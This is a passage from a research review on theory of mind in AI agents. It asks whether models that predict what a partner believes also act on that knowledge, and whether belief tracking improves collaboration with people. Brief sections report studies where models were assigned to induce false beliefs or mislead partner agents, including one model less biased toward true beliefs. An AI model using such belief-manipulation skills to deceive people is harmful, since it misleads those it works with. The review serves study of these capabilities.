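The model could have achieved much of its success by reading the chat carefully. In one game, a player wrote that they did not know how to make orange wool, and the partner replied that blue and red make orange. By the end, anyone could find the player's missing recipe by looking for one that appeared in the chat but not on the player's plan. Many of a partner's gaps could also be found with a simple rule that marks a recipe as missing when the partner asks how to make something, though this rule attributes ignorance to the partner only after they have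 admitted it.

Thewes also trained the model on the questions about the partner's state of mind and then tested it on missing recipes. This did not help, as the model scored 1.6 on its own gaps, the same as before, and 8.6 on its partner's. But the test is weak evidence against a link between the two skills, because a model that cannot produce answers in the right form may fail regardless of what it has learned about the partner.

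Thewes's results on video challenge the original study more clearly. With text alone, the model scored 65.1 on completed tasks, better than the 2021 video network and close to the human score of 67. When he replaced the video with random noise, the scores did not fall. He suspects that his method of selecting short clips missed the important moments. Even so, the chat evidently contained enough information to predict most of the players' answers about what they had made.

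Researchers could use the existing recordings for a stricter test of belief tracking. The log and videos should show whether Leo had the blue wool in view when Maya made it, and the chat shows whether she told him. A program in Maya's position could then predict whether Leo believes she has made it. A program that recorded only the facts would answer "yes" every time, while one that tracked Leo's beliefs should answer "no" or "maybe" when he had missed the event. The enlarged collection has about 720 sets of paired questions. If players disagreed about completed tasks in a fifth of them, as they did in the first 100 games, there would be roughly 140 cases, and only some of those would involve a change that one player had missed.

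## Knowing what a partner believes and acting on it

The programs in the MindCraft studies predicted what players believed but did not have to act on those predictions. Under Premise 4, an agent must also use its estimates well enough to help. Suppose a person wrongly thinks the mug is on the shelf. If someone asks the kitchen robot where the person thinks the mug is and it answers "on the shelf", it passes a false-belief test. But if the person says "I'll get the mug" a minute later and the robot stays silent, it has not used what it knows to help.

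### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. They measure the literal kind by comparing an agent's predictions about a partner with what the partner does. For the functional kind, they use regret:

regret = total reward from the best response to this partner − total reward the agent actually earned

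Their simplest test was rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move for 100 rounds. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best response wins every round and a random player averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
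| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock, paper, scissors, LLaMA-2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but still did about as badly as a random player. Riemer and colleagues had noticed in early trials that language models tended to play the three moves about equally often. That is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one that always plays rock.

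A mismatch like this is possible because a language model produces each answer from the text in its prompt. Riemer and colleagues asked for predictions with one prompt and for moves with another, so nothing carried the prediction over into the choice. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who expects rock will take this into account when choosing a move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". The models in the table date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the distinction between knowing what a partner believes and acting on it still applies.

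An agent can also act well without being able to answer questions about its partner's beliefs, as the robot that announces every change does. Riemer and colleagues accept this and say that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the partner. An agent that passes a functional test has therefore shown that it can help, as premise 4 requires, but not that it does so by tracking beliefs.

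### A household test of both abilities

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on the same tasks. They built 300 tasks in a simulated house, nearly all for two or three language-model agents. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In just over half the tasks, some agents also cannot message each other directly.

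The goals combine physical facts with statements about knowledge. Let K(a, p) mean that agent a knows p, either from seeing it or from being told. A kitchen task might have these goals:

- The mug is in the dishwasher.
- K(person, the mug is in the dishwasher).
- K(robot, K(person, the mug is in the dishwasher)).

The nesting goes up to three levels. A planning program checks that some sequence of actions and messages would achieve all the goals within the message limit. Only the physical goals count towards success in the task. The knowledge goals become questions at the end, when each agent has to predict, for example, what another agent would report about a cabinet.

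An agent could also fail because it is bad at finding or moving objects. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues ran each task with all private information revealed to everyone, and kept only the tasks in which the agents then succeeded. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information.

In one task, the agents had to put a picture frame on the correct kitchen cabinet. Agent A knew the frame belonged on cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen. Agent B knew the frame was on a stool in the closet but could not enter the closet. Agent C knew neither fact.

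| Turn | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A searched for objects and moved between rooms without sending a message |
| 5 | B told C to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which was a guess |
| 6–10 | C fetched the frame and put it on cabinet 40 |
| 12–13 | C reported this, and B replied that all the goals were complete |
| 16 | A asked C to move the frame to cabinet 43, but C had no messages left and the episode was ending |

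By turn 13, B and C had confirmed a false belief to each other. A could have prevented this by sending the cabinet's number on the first turn. To see the need, A only had to realise that its partners did not know the number, which is a first-order estimate. The failure shows that A did not give its partners information they lacked, but a rule such as "start by sharing any fact about the goal that only you were given" would also have prevented it, without belief tracking.

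The task also differs from the mug case because B began without the cabinet's number, whereas the person in the kitchen begins with a definite but outdated belief. The same difference applies to most of the benchmark, since the K operator records whether an agent has a piece of information. *EnactToM* is therefore a better test of keeping track of who knows what than of handling false beliefs.

### What the scores show

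In May 2026, Juneja and colleagues published results for seven models on two sets of tasks, standard and hard. Each model attempted each task three times. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agents completed the task and the percentage in which they answered the belief questions correctly.

| Model | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
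| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

Some attempts by the last three models are missing, and the researchers counted them as failures. The percentages are consistent with 40 tasks in each set, although each set officially contains 150.

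None of the seven models solved any hard task in all three attempts, while they averaged 45.0% on the hard questions. The success rates for single attempts, between 3% and 8%, are more informative than the zero. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time, with independent attempts, would succeed three times in a row on only one task in 8,000.

They are still low enough to show that the gap exists. Gemini-Pro answered the hard questions correctly in 63.3% of attempts and completed the task in 6.7%, so in at least 56.6% of attempts it answered correctly but failed the task. But the agents answered only after the episode ended, so an agent may have worked out what its partner knew from messages that arrived too late to use, as C could have done in the picture-frame task.

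The gap is different on the standard tasks, where both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. Every model scored higher on the hard set's questions than on the standard set's, so the hard tasks apparently came with easier questions.

The way Juneja and colleagues generated the tasks probably widened the gap. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, of which GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. According to an appendix, the system normally accepted a task only if the target model failed it with partial information. Selecting tasks this way would lower the models' success at acting relative to their scores on questions about beliefs. The selection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Gemini models were not used to choose the tasks, and their success also fell from about 40%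 to about 5%.

Juneja and colleagues then read 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to poor coordination of knowledge. In seven cases, an agent shared a crucial fact too late. In eight, an agent did its job without making sure that a teammate who needed to know about it knew. In four, agents wasted scarce messages on the wrong recipient or on something trivial. The rest included cases where an agent asked a partner to work in a room the partner could not enter.

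Some of these labels may not describe causes of failure. In one example, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told anyone. Since only the physical goals count towards success, its silence alone cannot have made the team fail.

### Acting to change what someone believes

If language models were generally unable to act on beliefs, they should also fail at producing a belief in someone else. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this by reversing the usual false-belief task. The model has to arrange events so that a character ends up with a particular belief, rather than read a story about Sally and her marble. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it cannot tell them anything.

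To make someone wrongly believe that a mug is on the shelf, the model could bring them into the kitchen to see it there, send them out and then move it. Some goals were second-order, such as making one character believe that another holds a certain belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same events had already happened and asked the model questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass, a model had to answer every question correctly or achieve every goal.

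| Model | Passed the questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Three models showed the familiar gap between knowing what a partner believes and acting on it, but GPT-5 did not. It acted successfully in 74 of the 102 tasks for which it answered a question wrong. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, though they suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at problems presented as agent tasks. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the human participants, 40 people who had passed two simple practice tasks. People's results varied less across settings, such as a hotel or a hospital.

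GPT-5.4, a newer model, completed only 3.3% of attempts at the hard household tasks. Apart from how those tasks were selected, the two studies differ in what the agent can see and control. In Slater and colleagues' world, nothing happens unless the model orders it, so the model always has full information about where everything is, and the characters follow its orders. In the simulated house, each agent sees only part of what happens and has to use a few messages to influence partners that make their own choices. GPT-5's success in Slater and colleagues' world suggests that a general failure to turn beliefs into actions is not the main difficulty in the house.

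The same skill can be used to mislead. A robot that knows a person will miss a change made while they are away can tell them about it, or can use their absence to hide something. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. Because the researchers assigned the goals, the results don't show whether the models would choose to deceive anyone.

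### Four reasons an agent can fail

A robot that lets the person walk to the empty shelf may have failed in any of several ways, and each needs a different fix.

| Explanation | What goes wrong in the kitchen | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor belief inference | The robot thinks the person saw it move the mug | Give it the person's true beliefs |
| Poor planning | It knows what the person believes but does not see that speaking would help | Tell it when to speak |
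| Poor communication | It decides to help but says only "I moved it" | Give it the exact words |
| Losing track of the task | It no longer has a correct record of where the mug is | Give it the true state of the room at every step |

The simplest way to study belief inference is to have a system infer beliefs without acting on them. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four people building a structure from large Lego blocks. Three directors each had a picture of one side of the structure, and only the fourth person could touch the blocks. Language models then read a record of everyone's speech, gestures and moves, and listed the beliefs the group shared.

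The researchers scored each list by its overlap with one produced by a rule-based program, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Over whole sessions, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as a backup, averaged 0.36. Two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, averaged 0.22 and 0.14.

These scores are low, but the rule-based list is a questionable standard. It counted something as common ground whenever at least two people accepted it, whether or not they knew they agreed. The list scored 0.37 when the researchers used it to predict the finished structure, while Qwen scored 0.67 working directly from the record. A tenth group failed to build the structure, and its members were so confused that there was hardly any common ground to find. For that group, Qwen and the GPT models matched the rule-based list perfectly.

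The same experiment suggests that models can lose track of the blocks themselves, which would make it hard for them to work out who is wrong about the blocks. The GPT models' predictions of the structure after each turn scored 0.38 when the models read only the builder's moves, and 0.03 when they also read the speech and gestures. The comparison is rough because the two versions required different answer formats.

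Losing track is also a large part of what *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) found in 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents. The agents solved four kinds of puzzle, and each agent in a pair had different information or tools.

| Puzzle | Success |
|---|---|
| Find four differences between two versions of a scene | 80% |
| Complete a grid when one agent can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
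| Guide a partner who cannot see the map | 55% |
| Describe four tangram figures so that a partner can put them in order | 34% |

Of all conversations, 60.5% succeeded. Failure to use feedback was the strongest sign of an unsuccessful conversation, occurring in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. In one tangram game, an agent submitted a sequence, learned that two figures were wrong, tried another sequence and then resubmitted the first. The agent could have avoided this repetition without estimating its partner's beliefs. In a grid game, both agents insisted that the pattern was finished and blamed the checking tool when it reported an error.

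GPT-4o was an old model when this study appeared in November 2026, and it also identified the errors in the conversations. Hernandez and Wilson did not ask the agents what their partners believed, so the results describe failures of collaboration but do not measure how often agents knew what a partner believed and failed to act on it.

Communication can fail even when each message is good. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) adapted the Lego task for language models. Three copies of one model acted as directors, and GPT-4o-mini was always the builder. On each turn, one to three directors sent a message, and the builder could then place or remove one block. The builder had a list of up to five moves that would bring the structure closer to the target, but did not always choose one of them.

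| Directors | Quality of spatial reasoning | Quality of messages | Progress after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven proprietary models | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Eight open models | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The models with better reasoning and messages made less progress. Progress also varied widely within each group. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest at 0.68, Mistral-7B scored 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.29. Nath and colleagues traced much of the difference to removals. A director that made good use of its own view noticed more apparent mistakes and asked the builder to take blocks away. Three directors could each ask for a different correction, and the builder used up its turns undoing work.

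Nath and colleagues call the second measure "mind modeling", but it does not test whether a director's beliefs about its partners are correct. GPT-4o-mini graded each message on criteria such as whether it added new information and used the director's own view. Only the grade for all the directors' messages taken together, based on whether they gave the builder enough information to identify a useful move, separated good turns from bad. Better estimates of what the builder knows might help directors provide that information, but agreeing that only one of them may request a removal on each turn might help just as much.

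Planning is harder to isolate, but *EnactToM* offers a hint. In early versions of the tasks, some agents' private instructions told them whom to ask and what to pass on. They followed these instructions and succeeded almost every time. In a later test, relaxing the check that kept such advice out raised the success rate from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents were evidently much better at carrying out a plan for sharing information than at devising one. Losing track also played a part. One agent that could message only a single partner tried to reach someone else, was told this was impossible, and later tried again.

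All the artificial agents in these studies worked with other artificial agents. A person in B's position might have asked which cabinet to use instead of guessing.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

The easiest remedy is to change the agents' instructions. Hernandez and Wilson added six pieces of advice to the prompts, such as treating a first interpretation as a guess and changing strategy after two failures. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5% over 200 new conversations. One piece of advice was to consider the partner's perspective, but the agents received all six together, so the result does not show how much that one contributed.

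In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model for something closer to the mug case. They made 590 examples set in simulated homes. In some, a robot had to correct a person's false belief. In a typical scene, Alice comes back to look for something that is no longer where she left it. The robot watches a video and writes down what it perceives, what it and Alice each believe, what it wants and intends, what it decides, and a sequence of actions such as opening the fridge.

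GPT-4o scored 2.91% on the actions when it went through all these steps, compared with 0.82% when it decided directly and 0.90% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Writing down beliefs helped, but its score was still very low. The trained model scored about 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and people did better than any of the existing models.

Part of the training rewarded the model for matching the steps that human annotators had written. A robot that told Alice where the object was would receive less reward if the annotators had expected it to fetch the object. Alice is also already searching in these scenes, which gives the robot a strong clue that it lacks in the mug case.

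In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tried a different kind of training, in a game where one of two boxes contained a reward. The first agent knew which one and had to guide or mislead the second through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. The researchers tested eleven open models that can process images, none larger than 15 billion parameters, in 200 games each, with no human players for comparison.

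Most of these models did not send clear signals. When InternVL3.5-14B was trying to help, it did move and look towards the right box, but the copy of the model playing the second agent almost entirely ignored these signals. Yan and colleagues report that a separate system with a hand-built belief-tracking module succeeded in every condition. When this system's first agent was meant to mislead, the second tended to choose the wrong box, which they interpret as successful deception. But the first agent still mostly moved and looked towards the reward, so the second may simply have distrusted honest signals.

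Yan and colleagues then trained two of the InternVL models to imitate this system's individual actions. The smaller model's score for misleading rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, but both models became worse at helping. The researchers suggest rewarding the outcome of a game instead of each step. In the kitchen, that would mean rewarding the robot whenever the person gets the mug without a wasted trip. Unless unnecessary remarks were penalized, such training could produce either a robot that tracks beliefs or one that announces every change, because both would earn the reward.

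## Whether belief tracking improves work with people

A robot that tracks beliefs and a robot that announces every change may both help a person find a mug that has been moved, though constant announcements may annoy the person. People can also look around, ask questions and get used to a machine's habits, which may make belief tracking less useful. Studies with human partners can show whether it still helps.

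### Robots that mention a missed change

Devin and Alami designed their robot to tell a partner about things they had missed. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a sushi-making task in which Buehler and colleagues studied how much such remarks help people. When participants had a false belief, the robot guided them to the right ingredient, and they recovered from their mistakes much earlier than participants who exchanged no information with the robot.

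However, a human operator secretly controlled the robot, so the experiment shows that a well-chosen remark helps, but not that a robot can choose one. The experiment also compared the remarks only with silence, so a robot that announced every change might have helped just as much.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested four automatic robots in an online simulation with 110 people. Each participant saw a room containing a teddy bear and a ball, which the robot had to put away. Fog then covered the room, and the toys swapped places. The robot asked whether to start with the object on the left or the right, so a participant who wanted the teddy bear first would choose the side where it used to be.

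| What the robot took into account | What it said on reaching a toy | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes and beliefs | Someone seems to have moved the toys; should it take this one or go to the other? | Followed the answer |
| Beliefs only | Someone seems to have swapped the toys | Picked up the toy |
| Wishes only | It was picking up the object the participant had suggested | Picked up the toy |
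| Neither | It was picking up the object | Picked up the toy, having gone to the side the participant had not chosen |

Participants rated how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score. The two robots that mentioned the swap each scored significantly higher than the two that did not. They also scored higher for helping participants understand what had changed, which is to be expected because the other two never mentioned it.

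Participants also rated how aware the robot was of what they knew about the room, which is a closer measure of belief tracking. The only significant difference was between the robot that considered both wishes and beliefs and the robot that considered neither, so hearing about the swap did not clearly convince people that the robot knew what they knew.

Because the fog hid the swap from every participant, a robot that announced all changes would have made the same remark as one that tracked beliefs. The researchers could distinguish the two by letting some participants watch the swap and checking whether the remark annoyed them. The study also measured opinions rather than performance. Every robot eventually put both toys away, so starting with the wrong one did little harm.

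Their belief model allows for the possibility that someone hears a remark without believing it, which a simple record of announcements would not. In one demonstration, the person heard about the swap and still told the robot to pick up the toy in front of it. The model kept a high probability that the person had the toys mixed up until the person could see which one the robot was carrying. But the person may have believed the remark and not cared which toy went first, in which case the model would have been wrong.

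### A busy kitchen in full view

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how well people and an agent performed together in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and fill orders against the clock. A person and an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, made three kinds of burger, worth 15, 20 or 25 points. The pair lost 10 points for each missed order or wrong dish, and cooked beef left too long in the pan caught fire.

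The agent had a theory-of-mind module that the researchers could switch off. Every 75 time steps in a 500-step game, a language model read the history of play and wrote up to 100 words about the person's habits and how the agent should adapt to them. Other parts of the agent used this text to choose actions and write messages.

The 68 participants played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing which agent had it. The researchers divided them into four groups by who could send messages. People sent theirs by clicking buttons, for instance to say that the team needed bread, while the agent wrote messages of fewer than ten words. The table gives the average of each person's best score with each agent.

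| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module did not significantly change these scores, but it made people feel better understood, by about a third of a standard deviation. The agent's share of the work rose by about two percentage points. Participants also reported understanding the agent slightly better. Most noticed a difference between the two agents, but they could not reliably tell which one understood people better.

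Keeping only each person's best score from three games would hide a benefit if the module mainly prevented bad games. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that the module reduced failures, but they compare failures only between the communication groups. Teams in which both sides could send messages had 0.77 more failures per game than teams in which only the person could.

The design of the game better explains the null result. Both cooks could see every ingredient, every order, what the other was holding and how long the beef had been cooking. Nobody could miss a change by leaving the room, so the two columns in the mug table would have matched unless someone wasn't paying attention. The module estimated the person's habits and plans, which is theory of mind, but there were almost no false beliefs for it to detect.

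Several burgers used the same ingredients, so a partner's plan was hidden at first, but it soon became clear from what the partner did. Participants said they worked out the agent's intentions by watching it. The module could update its description only about six times in a game, so the person might have changed plans long before the next update.

Some of its advice was also redundant. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, it observed that the person favoured the most urgent orders and recommended that the agent do the same. The agent's built-in rules already required it to prepare the order with the least time left.

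The researchers had first tested the module by pairing the agent with a simple program. The agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. They call this improvement significant, but scores varied so much between games that the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Chance could easily produce a gap that large, so the module may not have helped much to begin with.

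The effect of communication is harder to explain. Scores were lowest when both sides could send messages and highest when neither could. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, so clicking the buttons can't have taken them much time. The agent's messages may have distracted people, many of whom found them hard to follow while playing. Some also noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions. Others said that the messages saved them from repeating work the agent had already started.

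Pairs in the Lego task depended on talk because only the director knew what to build. In the burger game, both partners already had nearly all the information they needed, so messages took attention and added little. A spoken remark about a mug would interrupt a person less than on-screen text during a timed game. The game's result is good evidence that the distraction of communication can outweigh its benefit, but weak evidence of how distracting it would be in an ordinary kitchen.

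### Puzzles with and without a shared view

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Christian Poelitz, Finale Doshi-Velez and Siân Lindley adapted the puzzle that Gergle and colleagues had given to human pairs. Forty people each worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by typing messages. As in the original puzzle, a helper who could see the finished pattern guided a worker who could not. The worker now had 24 pieces to choose from, many of them alike. People and the model each took both roles.

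In half the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's progress whenever the worker sent a message. The other pairs had to rely on words. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four pieces in different arrangements, so they had a chance to agree on names for the pieces.

| Measure | What the researchers expected from work on human pairs | What they found with GPT-4.1 |
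|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | More with a shared view | More with a shared view |
| Accuracy from the first puzzle to the fourth | Improves | No significant change |
| Total words | More without a shared view | No significant difference |
| Clarifications and repairs | More without a shared view | Fewer without a shared view |

The last row is the most worrying. When partners in the Lego task could not see each other's work, human pairs checked more and stayed accurate, but pairs with GPT-4.1 checked less and solved fewer puzzles. They spent much of their conversation accepting what their partner had just said.

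The logs show how this happened. One person following the model's instructions asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the person's progress and went on to the next piece, when it could have asked the person to describe the grid. In another case, a person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. The model used identification numbers for the pieces, and some people began to use them too, with instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The model kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" even after its partner would have understood "the checkerboard".

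These results concern grounding rather than a belief-tracking module, because the researchers varied what the helper could see and did not compare models with and without a record of their partner's beliefs. To respond well to "is that right?", the model only needed to detect that it lacked information and ask for it. A separate record of the person's beliefs about the grid would not have helped if the model had never sought the information to fill it.

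The people may also have been partly responsible for the missing repairs. In an earlier experiment by Corti and Gillespie, which the researchers cite, people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they thought their partner was an AI. A robot that relies on its partner to object may therefore receive fewer objections than a human colleague would. The researchers limit their findings to GPT-4.1 and expect other models to behave differently.

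### Showing the work and asking about it

If a shared view helps this much, a designer might do better to provide one than to model the partner's beliefs. For example, a household robot could keep a list on the kitchen wall of everything it has moved. The list would serve several people without a separate record for each of them. It could also correct a false belief that the robot had no reason to suspect, because anyone who checked the list would see where the mug is now.

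But people have to check a list, and someone who is sure the mug is on the shelf has no reason to. A list would probably work best for things people expect to have changed, such as which chores are done, and worst for changes they do not suspect. More visual information does not always help. In the bicycle study, the head-mounted camera changed how people talked but did not make them faster.

An agent can also ask. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, built a language-model agent that sends a message only when it expects the message to be worth the trouble. The agent lists the assumptions behind its plan and arranges them in a tree of possible situations. It then scores the action it would take in each one:

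score = (probability of the situation × progress if the situation holds) − cost of the action

The language model estimates the probabilities and the progress. The cost of moving depends on the distance, and the cost of a message depends on its length.

Suppose the agent is looking for a cupcake. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to the cupcake being in the living room. Going there is worth 0.7 if the cupcake is there and carries a penalty of 0.2 either way, so the score is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.08. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the cupcake being elsewhere and its partner knowing where. Asking is worth 0.6 in that case and carries a penalty of 0.1 either way, so the score is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2. The agent asks because asking has the higher score.

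This agent still uses some theory of mind, because "my partner knows where the cupcake is" is a first-order attribution. But it makes the attribution only when it must decide something, and it needs no running record of what its partner believes.

Twelve people worked with three versions of the agent on household tasks in a simulated home, where neither partner could see into other rooms or closed cupboards.

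| When the agent sent messages | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| When it judged a message worthwhile | 72.4 |
| Never | 75.7 |
| Before every physical action | 114.3 |

People rated the selective agent significantly more trustworthy than the silent one and better at acting on their intentions. They also rated it more useful and efficient than the talkative one. One participant complained that with the talkative agent, "my workflow was constantly interrupted".

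The step counts are weaker evidence, because Seo and colleagues report no significance test for them and a gap of about three steps between the selective and silent agents is small for twelve people. The talkative agent was also bound to look slow, because every message used time it could have spent moving or carrying something. Still, the ratings suggest that people dislike both constant talk and complete silence, which is a problem for a robot that announces every change.

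Asking when unsure would not solve the mug problem, because the robot and the person are both sure they know where the mug is. To have a reason to ask, the robot would have to be unsure what the person believes, which means it would already be estimating that belief. Asking "Do you know I moved the mug?" would also interrupt the person about as much as telling them where it is. Questions are more useful when the person has information the robot lacks, such as what they plan to cook.

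### Policies that store no beliefs

An agent can also learn to work with people without separately estimating what they believe. Through many practice games, it can learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In self-play, it practises with copies of itself. The copies may settle on habits that no person shares, such as always walking clockwise round a kitchen, and then the agent gets in a human partner's way.

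In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues addressed this problem in Overcooked by training agents with a model of human behaviour as their partner. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* that these agents did better than self-play agents when human partners played imperfectly. Other researchers train an agent with varied partners so that it cannot depend on any one partner's habits. Others classify human teammates into types or have the agent infer hidden variables that describe its current partner.

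With these methods, an agent can become a better partner by learning what people tend to do, without a table of what each person thinks. But they have their own weakness, since most models of human behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues point out, assume that people's habits stay the same. A model of habits alone would wrongly predict that a person who usually gets the mug from the shelf will still go there after learning that it is in the dishwasher.

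The training partner also needs to make the kinds of mistakes people make. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, argue that engineers should pay attention to the advantages of human biases, which can make it easier to work out what others believe. A simulated partner trained on human games could reproduce these shortcuts and the mistakes they cause. But it will go to the wrong shelf only if people did so in those games.

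Such a policy might still track beliefs without being designed to, but whether it can depends first on memory. Suppose that on Monday the person watches the robot put the mug in the dishwasher, leaves the kitchen, and comes back and says "I'll get the mug." On Tuesday the person leaves before the robot moves the mug, then comes back and says the same thing. At the moment the person speaks, the robot sees and hears the same things on both days.

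A policy that responds only to the present scene must therefore act the same way on both days, however it is trained. It will either tell the person on Monday what they already know or let them walk to the empty shelf on Tuesday, so it cannot pass Keysar's comparison.

A policy with memory could pass the test. If it is trained with partners who sometimes miss changes, and penalised for both wasted trips and needless remarks, it will do better by remembering who was present for each change. Its network might learn to store something that works like the robot's second entry for the mug, even though nobody labelled it as a belief.

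Researchers could look for this by training a second program to read the person's belief from the network's internal activity. Even if that worked, the activity might reflect something that only correlates with the belief, as the features in the MindCraft programs probably did. A stronger test would be to alter that activity and check whether the robot began to warn people who already knew about the move. Researchers could also use the case of the talkative housemate to check whether the network had learned only "the person was out".

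Overcooked is a poor place to look for agents that track their partners' beliefs, because its cooks can usually see the whole kitchen. An agent trained there has little reason to remember what its partner missed. Good scores in the game are therefore evidence that some teamwork doesn't need explicit belief tracking, but they are not evidence against using it when partners come and go.

Language-model agents are a less clear-cut case. Shaji and colleagues had people and agents match the colours of boxes in a two-dimensional game. One partner had an axe and the other a pickaxe, so neither could finish alone. The models were not trained specifically to collaborate, but each agent had a private scratchpad for notes, such as what its partner seemed to know.

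Language models used as judges detected signs of perspective-taking, requests for clarification and other collaborative behaviour in the agents' play. Human partners were generally positive. They liked agents to share their plans and take the initiative, but wanted faster responses. These results are encouraging for designers who would rather not build a belief module, though a remark that sounds considerate may rest on a wrong guess about what the partner knows.

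### When explicit tracking should pay

Belief tracking is worth using only if it works better than other rules for choosing remarks, which depends largely on how often a partner already knows what the robot would say. Suppose the robot moves 20 objects while people come and go. One person missed 12 of the moves. They are about to use 4 of the moved objects and know where 2 of those are. As in the earlier kitchen calculation, a remark carries a penalty of 1 and a wasted search a penalty of 5.

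| What the robot mentions | Remarks | Wasted searches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Every change | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Every change the person missed | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Every change to an object they are about to use | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only changes they missed to objects they are about to use | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With these numbers, a robot that tracks beliefs but ignores the person's plans does worse than a silent one. Most of the reduction in the total comes from knowing what the person is about to do, which they may announce themselves. Adding belief tracking halves the remaining total, but only if the robot's estimates are right. If it wrongly thinks the person knows about one of the two objects they are looking for, it makes one remark and causes one wasted search. The total is then 6, which is worse than if the robot had mentioned every relevant change.

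Belief tracking can help only if changes are hidden from the person, and the null result in the burger game fits this condition. In the sushi and toy studies, people did hold false beliefs, and in both they benefited from a remark or at least appreciated it. But hidden information is not enough by itself. In Seo and colleagues' simulated home, partners could not see into other rooms, yet people working with the silent agent needed only about three more steps. Looking for a missing object apparently took little enough effort to make up for most of what the agent did not say.

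The seriousness of possible errors is a weaker argument for belief tracking than it may appear. More serious errors make it worse to omit a needed warning, but they also make it riskier to stay silent because of an estimate. Suppose that touching a hot pan is 100 times as bad as hearing a warning, and that the robot is 95% sure the person knows the pan is hot. The expected harm from silence is then five times that of a warning, so the robot should warn the person anyway. A rule to mention every hot pan would do just as well without any estimate. The studies provide little evidence about errors this serious, because their participants risked a lower score, an unsolved puzzle or a few extra steps.

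Belief tracking can be more useful when errors are serious but not dangerous, especially if messages are also a burden. Results from the burger game and the simulated home suggest that they can be, at least on a screen. A robot then has a reason to leave out what its partner already knows. When remarks take almost no effort, as when two people chat while washing up, the robot can mention every relevant change without estimating what its partner knows.

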